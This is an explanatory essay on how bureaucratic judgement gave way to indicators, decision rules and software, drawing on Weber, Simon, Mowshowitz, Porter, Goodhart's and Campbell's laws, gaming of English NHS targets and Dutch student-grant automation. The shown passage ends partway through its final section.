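# From Indicators to Automated Decisions: Human Judgement and Control over What Is Measured

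## From human judgement to indicators, rules and programs

Governments and firms make many decisions about individual people, such as who gets a flat, a loan, a benefit, a shift or a promotion. An official or manager can look into each case and judge it, but large organisations often record a few quantities about the case and apply a written rule to them. Since the middle of the twentieth century, they have used computers to apply many of these rules. Sociologists of bureaucracy, management theorists and scholars of computing have asked what becomes of the judgement of the people who used to decide, and who controls what the organisation measures.

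### A housing office in four steps

An invented case shows the sequence. A town owns a few hundred flats and has many more applicants than vacancies. One housing officer visits applicants at home, reads their letters, and picks the household she thinks needs it most when a flat becomes vacant. If someone asks her why, she describes the household.

After complaints that the officer favours people she likes, the council introduces a points score. A household gets 10 points for each person beyond two per bedroom, 1 point for each month on the waiting list, 20 for a doctor's certificate and 30 for a notice to quit. The officer works out the score and considers it, but still makes the choice herself. A year later the council adds a cut-off that she has to follow: households with 60 points or more get an offer, highest score first, and the rest get a letter of refusal. Finally the council buys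 a program. Applicants type in their own details, and the program adds up the points and sends the letters.

A family of five and a man living alone are both waiting for a flat. The family lives in a one-bedroom flat, which gives them 30 points for crowding, and 14 months on the list brings their total to 44. The youngest child has asthma and the bedroom wall is damp, but nobody has asked a doctor for a certificate and the form has no line for damp. The man has a certificate, a notice to quit and 12 months on the list, which give him 62 points. Using only her own judgement, the officer would have given the flat to the family. If she also had the scores, she might hesitate and would have to explain her choice, but she could still choose the family. Under the cut-off, she cannot. Once the program runs, the flat can be allocated without anyone in the office learning about the damp.

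Persons per bedroom, months on the list and the total score are all indicators, meaning recorded quantities that stand for the state or performance of a person, a unit or a system. The score is also a proxy, an indicator that people use in place of something that matters but is hard to measure directly, in this case housing need. Months on the list is a proxy if the council takes a long wait as a sign of need, but not if the council thinks that those who have waited longest should go first, because waiting time is then what it cares about.

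A target is a value of an indicator that someone must reach. If the council tells the officer to fill every empty flat within 21 days, that is a target for her, not for the applicants. The 60 points are part of a decision rule, which states which indicator values lead to which decision. They are not a target, because nobody has told the family to score 60. A decision rule is the same whether a clerk or a computer applies it, so by this definition the rule did not change when the council bought the program.

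Discretion is the room an official, manager or professional has to decide a case on its particulars. The officer began with a great deal of discretion and lost most, though perhaps not all, of it to the cut-off. Someone still has to decide whether a windowless box room counts as a bedroom, and if it does, the family drops to 24 points. Delegation means giving a decision to another person, office or machine while keeping, at least formally, the power to take it back. The council delegated first to the officer and later to the program. It can switch the program off whenever it likes, but that power may be only formal if it has since let the officer go and has nobody left who knows the applicants.

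Deciding a case is separate from choosing what the decision depends on. Buying the program changed only who decides, since the officer and the program both refuse the family on the same 44 points. If the councillors add a line to the form that gives 20 points for damp, the family rises to 64 and gets the flat, though the same program still decides. When the officer judged alone, she held both powers, and probably nobody noticed that there were two. The points score separated them while it was still on paper. When the officer decided cases, the office was what scholars of administration call a street-level bureaucracy, an agency in which officials who meet the public decide cases with real discretion. With the program it becomes a system-level bureaucracy, in which the people who design the software hold the discretion.

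### Weber's impersonal office

The complaint against the officer was favouritism, and the classic remedy for it is impersonal administration, which the German sociologist Max Weber described early in the twentieth century. *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of his *Economy and Society* (translated by Roth and Wittich, 1968), lists six features of the modern office: fixed areas of responsibility, a hierarchy of supervision, written files, specialist training, full-time work, and general rules that officials can learn. The rules matter most for the housing office. On Weber's account, an agency with legal authority over a matter may regulate it only in the abstract, not by a separate command for each case. He contrasts this with government through a ruler's companions and court servants, by individual privilege and favour. He thought the permanent office with fixed powers was historically the exception.

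Weber argued that bureaucracy spread because it was technically superior to other forms of administration. He likened its advantage to that of a machine over handwork, and credited it with precision, speed, continuity and lower friction. He considered "calculable rules", which officials apply "without regard for persons", its most important element. The more perfectly bureaucracy develops, Weber wrote, the more it is "dehumanized", meaning that it keeps love, hatred and everything else that escapes calculation out of official business. He did not mean this only as a criticism. He says the quality is valued under capitalism and also, less comfortably, by democrats, because people who demand equality before the law and protection against arbitrary treatment are asking for an administration that ignores who they are.

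Weber saw that formal equality does not give people without property the justice they may want, one that looks at their actual circumstances. He also remarks, in a parenthesis, that the bureaucratic apparatus makes it harder to handle each case individually, but he sets the point aside as belonging elsewhere. The family with the damp wall faces this problem. He then describes the image of the judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and delivers a verdict with reasons at the bottom. He suggests that people reject this image so angrily because a consistently bureaucratic justice would come close to it. But Weber did not treat discretion in a modern office as a return to favour, because he expected every official act to have a reason that one could debate, either a norm that covers the case or a weighing of ends and means. A housing officer who passes over the higher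 score and can explain why meets that expectation.

In such an office, it matters more who chose the rule. Weber's individual official is usually a small cog in a mechanism that only the people at the very top can start or stop. The mechanism will also work for anyone who gains control of it, and he observes that an occupying army need only change the top officials. Yet he thought that a political master faces trained officials as a dilettante faces experts, so control from the top may be weaker than it appears on the organisation chart. This is a model, which real offices fit to varying degrees. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), an entry in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, attributes the habit of using Weber's name for traditional bureaucracy in general to the later reception of his writings rather than to the writings themselves.

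### Simon's continuum

Some decisions are much easier to make by rule than others. Herbert Simon, the American theorist of organisations and a founder of artificial intelligence research, placed decisions on a continuum from programmed to non-programmed in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). Gorry and Morton (1971) quote his definitions in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*. A decision is programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and people have worked out a definite procedure for it, so that they need not start afresh each time. It is non-programmed to the extent that it is novel, unstructured and consequential. A clerk following a manual makes programmed decisions without a computer. Gorry and Morton preferred the words "structured" and "unstructured", partly to avoid suggesting that a computer is involved.

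According to Simon, a decision may have no set procedure because it is new, because its nature is elusive or complex, or because it is important enough to deserve custom treatment. Experience and better methods can reduce novelty and complexity, but importance depends on what people think a case deserves, so where a decision sits on the continuum is partly a choice. A town could have an excellent formula for allocating flats, for example, and still hold that a family's home is important enough for a person to consider.

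The continuum also applies within a single decision. Simon divides deciding into intelligence (looking for situations that call for a decision), design (working out possible courses of action) and choice. Gorry and Morton call a problem fully structured when people can write down a procedure for all three phases. Their example is a simple case of stock control, in which the firm knows demand and costs accurately and can predict delivery times. When stock falls below a set level, the system registers a problem, a standard formula gives the quantity to reorder, and the order goes out without anyone making a choice. If people can write a procedure for only one or two of the phases, the problem is semi-structured, and a person and a machine can share it. The housing program is like the stock system in design and choice, but it is much weaker in the intelligence phase because it registers only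 people who apply. An officer on her rounds might notice a household that never would.

Simon (1973) later took the idea of a continuum further, arguing that no real boundary separates well-structured from ill-structured problems and that machines would not need a new kind of problem-solving process to deal with ill-structured ones. If he was right, any list of decisions that only people can make will keep needing revision, though it does not follow that every decision that could be programmed should be.

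Organisations were moving decisions from human judgement towards rules and programs long before they had computers. Klahr and Leavitt's 1960s essay, *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, uses the payroll of a large manufacturer as an example. The firm specifies the steps, assigns each to a person and fixes the order, and the task "becomes programmed" while people are still doing all of it. A computer program can then replace this arrangement of people because the two have much the same design. Klahr and Leavitt add that new tasks often enter an organisation at the top in a vague form; senior people define them and pass them down to lower levels, which turn them into routine. Similarly, in the housing office, the council had decided what counted as need before the officer calculated any scores.

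### Mowshowitz on the mechanization of judgment

In March 1977 Abbe Mowshowitz, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, gave a public lecture on these matters at a symposium in New Paltz, New York. Mowshowitz (1977), in *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*, accepts Simon's continuum and asks what drives decisions along it. His answer is "bureaucratic rationalism", the drive of large organisations to put technical procedures in place of human choice wherever they can. Computers extend this drive, he argues, and did not start it. (Joseph Weizenbaum had published a moral case against letting computers make important decisions, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the year before.)

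The lecture centres on a comparison between computerised decision-making and the factory. Early manufacturers broke complex crafts into simple steps that machines could perform, and semi-skilled operators replaced craftsmen. Mowshowitz distinguishes the mechanization of tasks from the automation of control, and he regards computerised decision-making as the latest step in the automation of control. He says that middle managers are now being replaced as craftsmen were. This happens in three stages. Analysts first break a complex decision into simpler elements. A combination of people and machines, directed by senior managers, then replaces the skilled decision-maker. Finally, a fully programmed operation runs without people. He does not think this has to wait for breakthroughs in artificial intelligence, just as mechanized production did not depend on a single branch of engineering.

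The evidence on middle managers was mixed. Mowshowitz refers to studies that found them the most affected, with some posts eliminated, others redefined, and a net decline in autonomy and responsibility, but he does not name the studies there. About a decade earlier, Klahr and Leavitt had reported that the effects on intermediate levels were unclear and that computers had certainly not eliminated middle line managers. In 1971, Gorry and Morton complained that very few management information systems had changed how managers made decisions. The situation may have been different by 1977, but the craftsman comparison still seems more a forecast than a finding, and Mowshowitz concedes that nobody could yet run a corporation from a terminal.

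Mowshowitz's claim about judgement is more cautious than the title of his lecture. People form values through experience and express them by exercising judgement, so if their opportunities for moral judgement are limited, the ability "may atrophy". He later says that judgement, like motor skills, needs cultivation. He thinks the risk comes from a split in responsibility. As a department's decisions become better defined, its staff lose authority and keep only a technical duty, which a program may eventually take over, and nobody gives them a matching moral responsibility. In support he cites the white-collar crime of the time, including the researcher Donn Parker's finding that computer criminals commonly claimed to have hurt nobody but the corporation. This evidence is weak, because fraud has many causes and Mowshowitz does not compare the same people's judgement before and after a system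 arrived. He also argues that senior managers who receive only formal reports lose touch with events, and recalls Pentagon figures from Vietnam that counted more bridges destroyed than could have existed in the region.

Mowshowitz's argument about ends and means also bears on who chooses what a decision depends on. Management science, he says, models the manager on the scientist, who observes, forms hypotheses and picks the best one. But a scientist seeks the truth, while a manager seeks whatever the organisation wants. The comparison hides this difference because it takes the goals as given and directs all attention to the method. A policy dispute becomes a technical question that fewer people can take part in. In his view, an organisation that decides which evidence is admissible and which inferences are allowed has settled the conclusions in advance. His example is the medical sociologist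 Edward Peeples, who had gathered anecdotal evidence that thousands of poor Americans were living partly on pet food. Peeples rejected calls for a national survey because he thought hardly anyone would volunteer this to an interviewer. One can accept this and still want better evidence than anecdotes before spending public money. Mowshowitz's wording allows for that, since he says only that the insistence on "hard data" is not *always* disinterested.

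His main example is welfare. Welfare programmes are expensive and generate a lot of paperwork, so they attract both cost-cutting and computerisation. Because computers are good at tracking transactions, he argues, reformers who set out to improve welfare end up controlling fraud and standardising reports, and put technical feasibility ahead of recipients' needs. He draws on Ida Hoos's 1967 study of a failed attempt to apply systems analysis to welfare in California. In his reading, the analysts knew little about welfare, decided arbitrarily which data and objectives mattered, and modelled the agency's information needs on what computers could do.

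He then turns to the caseworker, acknowledging that the effects "can only be surmised". He expects no hard data until it is too late to do much about the trend, so he offers informed speculation. Standard reports would make heavier caseloads possible. The caseworker would become a "data gathering policeman", if the job survived at all, and a system that might have aimed to get people back on their feet would settle for keeping them in custody, so to speak. He grants that a well-designed system might cut paperwork and improve clients' chances of receiving benefits for which they are eligible, but he considers these short-term gains. Any time saved would go into more clients per caseworker, and an agency that had paid for the system would resist giving it up.

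Later experience only partly supports this account. Raso and Adelmant, in *Bureaucracy*, agree that computing continues an old administrative practice, noting that an early calculating device sped up the 1890 United States census. But they find that software mostly moves human work elsewhere instead of eliminating it. In Universal Credit, the British welfare programme, claimants enter their own details, employers supply wage data, and software calculates the monthly payment, but caseworkers still interview people and write to them. Norway's automatic child benefit comes much closer to Mowshowitz's last stage, because software finds the recipients in government databases and pays them without a caseworker. The recipients do not have to fill in a form either, and it is hard to see what they have lost.

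Mowshowitz would probably have replied that such cases are weak evidence about the general direction. He rejected as specious the argument that a computer is a neutral instrument, as fit for decentralising an organisation as for centralising it. Computers are instruments, he says, "but they are not neutral", because what people can do with them depends on the social and historical setting in which they use them. He accepts that the technology could in principle support radically different kinds of organisation, but argues that using it to share power is much harder to bring about than using it for control, since large hierarchical organisations introduce the systems for their own purposes. One could test this claim by comparing what different kinds of organisation do with similar software, but the lecture contains no such comparison. His most sweeping claim is that humane systems are incompatible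 with innovation "in the service of bureaucratic rationalism". The qualifying phrase makes this claim hard to test, because he could presumably answer any example of a humane system by saying that it served some other purpose.

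## How indicators take over decisions in a bureaucracy

The council in the housing example made its points score binding with a single vote. Larger organisations usually make an indicator binding in stages, and the people who agree to one stage do not necessarily intend the next. Someone defines categories, staff record cases under them, an office adds up the records, a superior compares the totals, a minister or manager sets a threshold, and a reward or penalty then depends on which side of the threshold a unit falls. Some information about the cases is lost at every stage.

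### Six steps from a record to a consequence

English ambulance services had gone through all six steps by 2003. They were part of the National Health Service (NHS), the tax-funded British health system, which ran hospitals and ambulances through local organisations called trusts. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the scheme, which applied only to England.

Staff put an emergency call in Category A if the patient's life was in immediate danger. The figures did not distinguish between a cardiac arrest and a severe asthma attack within this category, and they left out patients who fell just outside it. The ambulance trust then recorded how long the crew took to arrive. The response time did not show what the crew did on arrival or whether the patient lived. Bevan and Hood report that it was also ambiguous when the clock should start. Starting it when the phone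 rings gives a longer time than starting it when the caller has given an address.

Next the trust turned its response times into one number, the percentage of Category A calls that crews reached within eight minutes. An arrival after nine minutes lowers it as much as an arrival after forty. The percentage also doesn't show whether the patients who waited longer than eight minutes lived all over the county or in the same few villages. Officials who compared the trusts lost sight of local circumstances, such as how far crews had to drive, and of differences in how staff applied the categories. Some trusts logged fewer than 10 per cent of their emergency calls as Category A and others more than 50 per cent, so two trusts with the same result could be reporting on very different groups of patients.

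The threshold was 75 per cent, so trusts at 40 and 74 per cent both missed it, and a trust at 95 gained nothing over one at 76. The target had existed since 1996 without much effect, and in 1999–2000 some trusts still managed only 40 per cent. From 2002–03 the government made it a key target in the "star ratings", which gave each trust a published annual score of zero to three stars based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers of trusts with poor ratings risked public embarrassment and dismissal. An official who merely notices a low percentage may ring the manager and hear about a flooded road, but if the rating follows from the percentage by rule, the manager's explanation cannot change it.

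Bevan and Hood borrow a comparison from an earlier book on performance indicators by Carter, Klein and Day, who thought most indicators were tin openers rather than dials. People can act directly on a dial's reading, while a tin opener only helps them look inside. The percentage of ambulance calls reached in eight minutes was probably a decent tin opener, but once the government tied star ratings and jobs to it, everyone had to act on the percentage itself.

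Organisations accept these losses partly because a summary is useful only if it leaves things out. By the mid-2000s the English scheme covered about 600 organisations, and no ministry could have read all their call logs. The losses are also hard for senior officials to see. The person who took the call knows about the asthma attack, but the official who sets the threshold may only have seen percentages. Managers may also welcome a target because they then know what counts as success. Before targets, their superiors often put them in a "double bind", giving them conflicting and half-stated objectives so that they failed whatever they did.

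### Distrust and fixed calculation

All this explains why an organisation would want a summary, but it explains less well why officials would give up the freedom to depart from it. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter argues that officials adopt fixed calculation when outsiders distrust their judgement. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) illustrates the argument with income tax. Porter says that no one has discovered a formula for a just tax, but tax codes are rigid because people given only guidelines would plead hardship or point to their other services to society. A body of "accountant-kings" could instead decide what each person should pay, and might even do a better job than the rules, but taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power.

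Porter suggests defining an elite as the people entitled to exercise discretion over matters of public interest. On this view, a profession that has to calculate by rule is weak in one respect. Leading American accountants argued in the 1920s and 1930s that figures alone often mislead and that accountancy is an art of interpretation. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence, so they wanted standard categories, and largely got them. The actuaries and accountants of Victorian England kept more of their discretion. *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), Jerome Ravetz's review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how they fended off government attempts to standardise insurance firms' accounts. They asked the public to rely on their skill and argued that too much openness would cause needless alarm. The industry had already had serious scandals, so this discretion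 was not obviously good for policyholders.

Porter's main case is the United States Army Corps of Engineers, which built canals, harbours and flood defences. His chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* reports that early in the twentieth century people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so there was little need for standard methods. American estimates had long been loose. *The origin of cost–benefit analysis* (Jiang and Marggraf, 2021) reproduces a government board's 1826 figures for a canal from the Chesapeake to the Ohio, with a cost of about $22 million and benefits of about $82 million. The benefits included both the rise in land values and the extra produce from the land, so an economist today would probably suspect that the board counted some of the same gain twice.

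The Flood Control Act of 1936 made the comparison of benefits and costs a legal requirement. Congress could now authorise a flood-control project only if the Corps found that its benefits exceeded its costs. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and did not check its calculations very closely. The closer scrutiny came from electricity companies, which objected to public dams, and railways, which objected to canals. Both sent representatives to the hearings, where they made the Corps explain its sampling, its freight forecasts and its assumptions about interest rates. Porter says they won few of these disputes but made it very difficult for the Corps to defend its discretion.

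Other government agencies caused the Corps more trouble. The Corps was responsible for flood control and the Bureau of Reclamation for irrigation, and both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the balance between flood-control and irrigation benefits was to determine which agency got the project. The agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau of Reclamation, and the open fighting lasted more than a decade. An interagency committee tried to settle such disputes with a common set of methods, the "Green Book" of 1950. Jiang and Marggraf note that the Bureau of Reclamation rejected the Green Book's restrictions on counting indirect benefits, which shows how much could still depend on the choice of what to count. In 1952 the Bureau of the Budget issued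 its own, stricter standards.

Porter, looking back after twenty-five years, writes that the Corps's engineers had definite ideas about which rivers suited a dam or canal and adopted the calculations reluctantly. When critics challenged their plans, they responded "with the pose that it was all a matter of calculation". Opponents could then hold them to that standard in hearings and in court, so the engineers had to turn their makeshift sums into formal ones. An important reason indicators take over decisions is that officials who defend a judgement by citing a number will find it awkward, the next time, to say that the number is only one consideration.

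Porter compares the Americans with French state engineers, who had the better economic theory. The French engineers belonged to the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées (bridges and roads), founded in 1716. By 1830 one of them, Henri Navier, had a rule that the state should build a canal if the savings on transport would at least cover the canal's annual cost. A canal that cost 100,000 francs a year and saved 2 francs a ton would therefore have to carry at least 50,000 tons a year. In 1844 Jules Dupuit improved on this by measuring what users would have been willing to pay beyond the price, an idea that economists still use. Yet the French administration never turned these methods into a general standard. Jiang and Marggraf attribute this mainly to the corps' legally recognised monopoly, which meant it had no rival to satisfy. Its members exchanged ideas in their own journal and produced a variety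 of measures. French decision-makers also gave weight to things they did not quantify, such as security and the centralisation of government.

The comparison is evidence against the idea that engineers adopt fixed rules because they like numbers. The French liked numbers at least as much, and *The engineer as judge* describes how they were already presenting themselves as impartial judges of the public interest by the late eighteenth century. Their judgement had a standing that the Americans' lacked. But the comparison covers only two cases, about a century apart, and one tradition grew out of transport while the other grew out of water projects. The Americans also faced pressures other than distrust. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) describes how Congress ordered studies of all the major river basins in 1927, and how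 the Corps used some quantification over the next decade to control its own growing programmes, starting well before the worst of its disputes with other agencies. Porter's explanation seems to account better for why the rules became uniform and binding than for why the engineers calculated in the first place.

Distrust can also be deserved. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview with the developer Adam Florin, Porter warns against idealising a welfare system in which a few individuals award benefits according to their own sense of need. Those individuals may respond to the suffering of people close to them, and applicants whom others see as different would do especially badly. Porter thinks professional discretion can temper the rules. The amount of discretion that remains varies, and even accountants who appear to do only routine sums make many judgements that nobody sees.

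### How consequences change an indicator

An indicator can mislead the people who act on it even if nobody tries to influence it. Suppose every unit has a true quality V, and its recorded score U is V plus a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to V. Let m be the average score. If quality and error both follow a bell curve, the expected true quality of a unit with a score of u is

E[V|U=u] = m + k(u − m)

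where k is the variance of true quality divided by the total variance, which is the variance of quality plus the variance of error. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) If quality and error vary equally, k is one half, and a unit that scores 20 points above average is, in expectation, truly 10 points above. The other 10 points are luck. Units with very high scores tend to be both good and lucky, so the best estimate of their quality "shrinks" towards the average. Units with very low scores are likewise probably better than they look.

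The correction is large when the outcome is rare. Bevan and Hood mention surgical death rates of about 2 per cent, where one extra death can transform a surgeon's figures for the year. Suppose each surgeon does 100 operations a year and true death rates differ between surgeons with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. Chance adds a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so k is 0.49/(0.49 + 1.96), or 0.2. A surgeon who records a death rate of 5 per cent then has an expected true rate of about 2.6 per cent. With five years of records k rises to about 0.56, but a hospital that waits five years leaves a surgeon who really is dangerous operating for longer. A published threshold usually hides this choice because it doesn't show how much of the score is error.

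The formula assumes that the error is random, but that assumption is no longer safe once people have something to gain from the score. The American psychologist Donald Campbell described this problem in the 1970s, in what is now called Campbell's law. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will tend to distort the work it should monitor. The economist Charles Goodhart arrived at a similar law from British attempts to control inflation through the money supply. Bevan and Hood quote his version, in which any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it" for purposes of control.

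Campbell's law covers more than Goodhart's, though people often treat them as the same. If a school's exam results rise because teachers coach pupils in exam technique, the link between results and learning has weakened, as Goodhart's law predicts. If the teachers also drop everything that is not in the exam, the education itself has got worse, which only Campbell's law covers. Neither law gives a rate, so an organisation cannot use them to work out how much pressure an indicator can bear. The shrinkage formula gives a rough idea of how much manipulation weakens an indicator. If some units manipulate their scores more than others, and this adds a third source of variation that is unrelated to quality and as large as each of the other two, k falls from one half to one third. If a unit scores 20 points above average, its true quality is then estimated at less than 7 points above average.

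Bevan and Hood apply Goodhart's law to Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical method applied to past records would have picked him out in 1988, but it would also have put many innocent doctors under suspicion of murder. Bevan and Hood doubt that the method would have caught Shipman if he had known about it, because he seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, and he could have kept the number of deaths below a published threshold. Nobody can test this claim, but it shows why a pattern in old data may not work as an alarm.

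An accurate indicator can still do harm. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in 1991 with a model of a worker who has more than one task. In a simple version, the worker puts effort a into a task that the employer measures and effort b into one that the employer cannot measure. The employer pays a bonus of w for each unit of measured effort, and the worker's cost C depends only on total effort. The worker's payoff is

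w·a − C(a + b)

Moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one takes no extra effort and adds the bonus w to the worker's pay. The worker therefore does best to move every hour, however small the bonus. The indicator still records the measured task correctly, but it is no longer a good proxy for the whole job.

Holmström and Milgrom also allow for people doing some work without a bonus. If the employer needs both tasks, a flat wage can then be better than any bonus on only one of them. The result is less extreme if the worker prefers some variety or if doing one task well helps with the other. Bevan and Hood take the model to show that neither a few good measures nor a larger number of poor ones will avoid serious distortion. The same problem arises with productivity rates in warehouses and exam results in schools.

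### Targets and gaming in the English health service

The English star ratings tested these ideas, and on the reported figures the policy succeeded. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments; by the spring of 2004, only 5.3 per cent did. After the ambulance target became part of the ratings, even the worst ambulance trust reached nearly 70 per cent of Category A calls within eight minutes. At the end of March 2003, according to the official count, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had not adopted star ratings, 10, 16 and 22 per cent of waiting patients respectively had waited that long.

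Bevan and Hood then ask how much of this was genuine. They cite an inspection by the Commission for Health Improvement, a health regulator, which found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. The number of calls should fall fairly smoothly as response times get longer, but the corrected data had a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it. There were also strong allegations that some trusts had met the target by moving depots from the countryside to towns. This would have got ambulances to more patients within eight minutes, while people in rural areas waited longer. Some patients in urgent need got a lower priority than less serious cases in Category A.

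Some hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials measured waits in emergency departments. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within the four-hour target, which may have left no ambulance free for someone else. To meet a separate target that patients must get a bed within 12 hours of emergency admission, some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that they had dealt with 96 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said they had been dealt with in that time.

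For planned admissions, the National Audit Office found in 2001 that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some adjustments were made by junior staff following incorrect procedures, and others looked deliberate. Spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors in 19 but evidence of deliberate misreporting in only three. In the worst case that Bevan and Hood report, a large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients without false figures, by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, which is probably an underestimate. Holmström and Milgrom's model describes this case closely, except that the hospital was trying to satisfy a government rather than earn a bonus.

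The English managers were repeating some habits of Soviet factory directors. The directors learned to exceed the plan slightly but never by much, because the planners would base next year's target on this year's output. A uniform target avoids that problem but gives the best performers no reason to stay ahead of it. Ambulance trusts, for example, tended to reach the 75 per cent target and stop there. The Soviet planners had little interest in exposing manipulation, since their superiors judged them by the same output figures as the factories. Bevan and Hood suspect something similar in England, where much of the performance data came from the trusts and nobody audited it systematically.

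This lack of auditing also limits their case, because they had to rely on scattered inspections and anecdotes. The share of organisations that manipulated their figures ranged from 7 to 33 per cent in the studies they cite. They accept that reported performance improved dramatically, but conclude that nobody knew how much of the improvement was real or how far worse performance elsewhere had offset it.

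### Did waiting times really fall?

*Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compares waits for planned hospital admissions in England and Scotland. The two countries had run much the same health system until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own. From 2000, England set a maximum wait of 18 months, to fall in steps to six months by 2005, and threatened to dismiss managers who missed the target. Scotland kept its 12-month guarantee until 2003 but did not back it with strong sanctions.

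The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in Scotland from the change in England over the same period. This removes any fixed difference between the two countries and anything that affected both equally. It gives the effect of the policy only if waits in the two countries would otherwise have moved in parallel, and Propper and colleagues found no significant difference between the countries' trends before the policies diverged. Depending on the data, the proportion of waiting patients who had waited more than six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England than in Scotland. On the lower estimates, this was a fall of about 20 per cent from the 1997 level. The fall was about 35 per cent for waits of more than nine months and about 60 per cent for waits of more than a year.

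Hospitals might have produced this result by adjusting their lists, so Propper and colleagues checked the official lists against hospital discharge records, which neither government used to monitor waiting times. Managers had much less reason to alter those records, and the estimated effects were very similar. This is good evidence that the gain was real. However, English waits fell less clearly in the discharge records than in the official lists, and Scottish waits lengthened in 2001 and 2002. The estimate therefore includes some deterioration in Scotland that Propper and colleagues assume England would otherwise have shared.

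The Scottish lists also show how many patients a category can hide. Patients who had turned down an admission date, or whom doctors considered a low priority, received a special code, and the government left them out of the published figures. In December 2002 this excluded about 30,000 of the 109,000 people waiting. The published figures showed almost nobody in Scotland waiting more than a year, but Propper and colleagues found that Scotland would have missed its target under the English rules. Scotland's statistics were more flattering than England's even though it had no harsh target regime, so strong sanctions are evidently not the only reason official figures look better than they should.

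The results held up with controls for health spending, staffing and the general health of the population, although the estimated effect became smaller, especially with the control for staffing. A comparison of only two countries cannot rule out every other difference between them, or separate the effect of the targets from that of the threat of dismissal that came with them. The paper values the time saved above the six-month mark at around £58 million, or about 0.1 per cent of the NHS budget, and treats this as a lower bound because it excludes shorter waits.

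Their data could not show whether other care had suffered. The Office of Health Economics (2016), in a seminar report, describes a follow-up paper which found that quality, as measured by deaths and readmissions, had not fallen. This makes a general decline in hospital care unlikely, but a patient who goes blind after a cancelled appointment would appear in neither measure. Propper's comparison covers only planned admissions, so it does not affect the evidence on ambulances. The two studies are fairly easy to reconcile. Waiting is bad in itself, so a hospital that really shortens its waits helps its patients, even if it acts only to improve its star rating. A response time is mainly a proxy for saving lives, and an ambulance trust could improve it without saving any more people.

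Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets, because the alternatives also had well-known faults. They proposed independent audits of the data, some uncertainty about what inspectors would measure and when, and more face-to-face scrutiny, including random visits. A visitor to the children's heart surgery unit at Bristol, where death rates were very high in the 1990s, might have learned of the problem from distressed staff. Such visits would restore human judgement as a check on the numbers. But when they wrote, the government was moving towards self-assessment and readily available data, and was giving responsibility for data quality to the Healthcare Commission, which had no physical presence in the trusts.

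## How a bureaucratic rule becomes a computer program

A rule turned the figures into the English star ratings, but people still had to act on the ratings. By then, some Dutch agencies were letting computers decide individual cases. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this happened with student grants and traffic fines, and distinguishes three types of bureaucracy by who has discretion.

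The housing office changed from a street-level bureaucracy to a system-level one when the program took over the officer's decisions. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote the standard account of street-level bureaucracy in 1980, arguing that the routines officials invent to cope with their workload effectively become the policy. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the intermediate type, officials still process cases, but they enter the details into fixed electronic forms, and the computer proposes or makes the decision. Any discretion they have left is in how they fill in the form and whether they accept the result. In a system-level bureaucracy, staff handle individual cases only when someone complains or objects, and the designers who translate the law into software include lawyers as well as IT specialists. Bovens and Zouridis apply this scheme only to "decision-making factories",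 large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework. They leave open whether it fits teaching, nursing or policing.

### Student grants and speeding fines

Dutch scholarship officials once had to decide whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to award. The education ministry regarded a scholarship more as a favour than a right. Officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They knew most of their students, and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing or asked a dean about their progress. They also decided that a girl should get less than a boy, because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. A student who had borrowed the car might never have learned why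 the grant was refused. The same discretion allowed both the phone calls and the rule about sewing.

The department installed its first computers in the mid-1960s, to store information and print the officers' decisions. Bovens and Zouridis explain how standardisation then spread backwards from the last step of the process to the first. A standard letter needs a fixed set of outcomes, so someone has to define categories of case. With those categories, the office can assess each case by a standard method. The method determines which facts the office needs, so it can put them on a standard form. The growing number of applicants also encouraged standardisation. By the early 1980s, an officer could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice pressed a button to accept it.

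The Student Finance Act of 1986 set out the assessment in detail. A new agency replaced the officers with form processors, who typed in what students had written. The computer then made the decision and printed it, and a person assessed the application only if the student formally objected. About ten years later, after many complaints from students and from staff whose work had become like a conveyor-belt job, the agency reorganised again. Students increasingly entered their own data, and the form processors began to disappear too. Bovens and Zouridis call the 1986 agency screen-level because people still sat at the screens. But those people had no say in the decisions, so the main change in discretion had already happened.

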